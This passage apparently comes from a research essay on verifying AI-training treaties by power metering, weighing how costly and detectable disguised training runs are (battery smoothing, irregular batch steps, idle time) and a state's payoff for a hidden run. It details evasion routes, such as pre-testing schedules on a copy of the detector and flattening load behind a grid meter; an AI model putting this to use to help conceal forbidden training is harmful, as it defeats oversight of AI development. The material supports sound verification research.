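Battery prices also change quickly. NLR's *Utility-Scale Battery Storage*, a US national laboratory's cost data, assumes that the price was 30% higher in 2023 than in 2024, a fall of about 23%. Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* reports that costs fell again in 2025, by more than the 11% that the research firm BloombergNEF had forecast. However, Energy-Storage.news' *Lazard* reports that the cost of storing electricity in the United States has risen since restrictions on Chinese cells took effect. Flattening a load may therefore cost some parties to a treaty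 considerably more than others.

The cost of wear is harder to estimate. Cole and colleagues assume a 15-year life with about one full cycle a day, and warn that their upkeep estimate may be too low for a battery that is used more heavily. With an 80% drop, the one-hour battery would move about 400 MWh a day, or seven times its capacity. If wear depended only on the energy moved, the battery would last about two years and cost $16 million a year to replace.

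But each step uses less than 0.01% of the battery's capacity, and such shallow cycles damage it much less than full ones. If the battery lasted all 15 years, it would cost only $2.3 million a year. An operator could also add supercapacitors to handle the fastest swings. Mohammadi and colleagues report that supercapacitors tolerate very frequent cycling with minimal degradation.

### Disguises that change the training run

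An operator who cannot put energy storage between the chips and the verifier's meter has to change the computation, which adds far more overhead. The table converts the published measurements into the time or computation a disguised run would need, as a multiple of a normal run. The detection rates come from different instruments, so they are not directly comparable.

| Type of disguise | Measured cost | Multiple of a normal run | Detection |
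|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised full training, measured at the board | 28–56% of throughput lost | 1.4–2.3 | At least 99% of five-second recordings |
| Diluted LoRA, measured at the board | 34–69% of throughput lost | 1.5–3.3 | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Idle time between steps, simulated facility meter | 159% more time | 2.6 | 76% of five-minute recordings |
| Irregular steps with larger batches, simulated facility meter | 267% more data | 3.7 | 45% of five-minute recordings |
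| Irregular steps with the usual average batch, simulated facility meter | 93% more data | 1.9 | 27% of five-minute recordings |

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the throughput losses in the top two rows on four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest model had the lowest loss for each type of disguise, 28% and 34%. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a frontier run would lose the same share of its throughput.

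Adding more idle time did not improve concealment. When Kimpson and colleagues added enough to make the run take 2.6 times as long, the tracker missed 24% of recordings, but at 4.8 times as long it missed 12%. Irregular steps were the only disguise that hid most recordings, and they did not measurably reduce throughput.

### Why irregular steps learn less

A small batch of data gives a noisy estimate of the best correction to the model, and a larger one averages out some of the noise. Beyond a certain size, more data barely improves the estimate. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018 for the progress one step makes, as a fraction of the progress it would make with an exact correction:

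h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

B is the batch size, and B_noise is the critical batch size, at which a step makes half the possible progress. Doubling the batch from the critical size raises that fraction only to two thirds.

Suppose an ordinary run always uses the critical batch size, so every step makes 0.50 of the possible progress. Another run processes the same amount of data, but half its batches are a fifth of that size and half are 1.8 times that size. Each small batch makes 0.17 of the possible progress and each large one makes 0.64, for an average of about 0.40. The large batches gain less than the small ones lose, so the irregular run needs about 24% more data to make the same progress.

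Kimpson and colleagues measured the real penalty by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. The disguised runs used the same data in the same order as ordinary training and changed only how much of it went into each step. The schedule with larger batches needed 267% more data than ordinary training to reach the same loss, and the schedule with the usual average batch size needed 93% more. Retuning the optimiser separately for each kind of training reduced the 93% to 81%.

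The formula explains why irregular steps are wasteful but does not reliably predict how wasteful they are. It predicted 163% for the schedule with larger batches, but the measured figure was 267%. That prediction ranged from 53% to 184% depending on the critical batch size, which differs between runs.

The experiment was also tiny. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly 500 million times fewer than training Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Kimpson and colleagues tried only a few schedules, and an operator with a large research team might find one with a smaller penalty. The 93% figure is the best available estimate, but it could be far from the penalty at frontier scale.

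### What a full day of observation changes

A disguise that works on most five-minute recordings may still fail over a day, because a verifier can combine the day's 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each irregular schedule and applied their combined test, which limits false alarms to 0.1%.

| Time observed | Runs detected, larger batches | Runs detected, usual average batch |
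|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Within six hours, the test therefore caught every run of the schedule that hid 55% of individual recordings. The other schedule escaped in 13% of runs, and watching for longer would hardly help. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the same test would never catch them.

Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its cadence, which matters if a state needs several hidden runs to develop a model. An operator whose first run escaped could keep the same cadence for the next one. If each run had a 13% chance of escaping, the chance that both escaped would then be much closer to 13% than to the 1.7% expected if the runs were independent. The operator in the study also knows how the detector works, so it could test a planned schedule on its own copy of the detector and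 start the run only if the schedule passed.

The verifier can also improve its chances of detecting a run. In a separate test, a version of the tracker that adds up the evidence from all possible paths, not just the best one, detected the harder schedule in 36% of recordings, up from 28%. Kimpson and colleagues did not report how many more runs this would catch over a day.

The extra computation that irregular training steps need also helps a verifier who measures energy. In Kimpson and colleagues' study of covert computing, hidden work could still use 5.9% of a chip's capacity under the strictest assumptions. If that work used irregular steps and needed 93% more computation, it would achieve only as much as ordinary training on about 3% of capacity.

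### When flattening costs almost nothing

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding a training run from a power meter is expensive. Their evidence supports this for methods that alter the computation, although the size of the penalty at frontier scale is uncertain. It doesn't support the same conclusion for energy storage, which doesn't slow the run.

Many sites will already own the equipment needed for smoothing. Song and colleagues cite a study finding that backup power supplies could smooth AI loads cost-effectively. The small batteries in these supplies would wear out quickly, but an operator that had already installed a larger battery for the grid would pay only for the electricity the battery loses and some extra wear. For the 100 MW cluster with an 80% drop, the lost electricity would cost less than $400,000 over a 90-day run.

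A battery can pay for itself before training begins. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that xAI got grid power for its Memphis site unusually quickly partly because it agreed to reduce its demand when the grid was under strain, which batteries make easier. If a $34 million battery brought the 100 MW cluster online one month earlier, the extra month of computing would be worth $50 million. The flat load profile would then be a by-product of a sound investment.

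### How a state might weigh the price

Suppose a state wants to use the 100 MW cluster for a forbidden 90-day run. Hardware and electricity would cost about $160 million. Irregular steps that need 93% more computation would lengthen the run to 174 days and raise the cost to about $310 million. The extra $150 million is small for a government that considers the model vital to its security, and Scher and Thiergart think a determined state might well accept a run twice as long. The delay may also matter less under a treaty if rivals have stopped training such models.

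The chance of being caught should matter more. Let V be the value of the model to the state, L the loss if inspectors discover the run, C the cost of the run, and p the chance of escaping. The attempt is worthwhile on average if:

p × V > (1 − p) × L + C

If p is 13%, the model would have to be worth more than 6.7 times the loss from discovery plus 7.7 times the cost of the run. For a $310 million run, the cost term alone is $2.4 billion.

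A longer run also gives whistleblowers, intelligence services and other checks more time to expose it. Suppose that together they have a 1% chance of doing so each day, independently of the power meter. A 90-day run would escape them about 40% of the time, but a 174-day run only 17% of the time. Since the irregular 174-day run has a 13% chance of escaping the meter, it would escape detection altogether about 2% of the time.

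If the verifier had a meter only at the grid connection, a state could use storage to flatten its load completely and avoid both the delay and detection by the meter. It would have about a 40% chance of success, at almost no extra cost. A meter between the storage and the chips would record the run's full beat, and the tracker would probably detect the run within the first hour.
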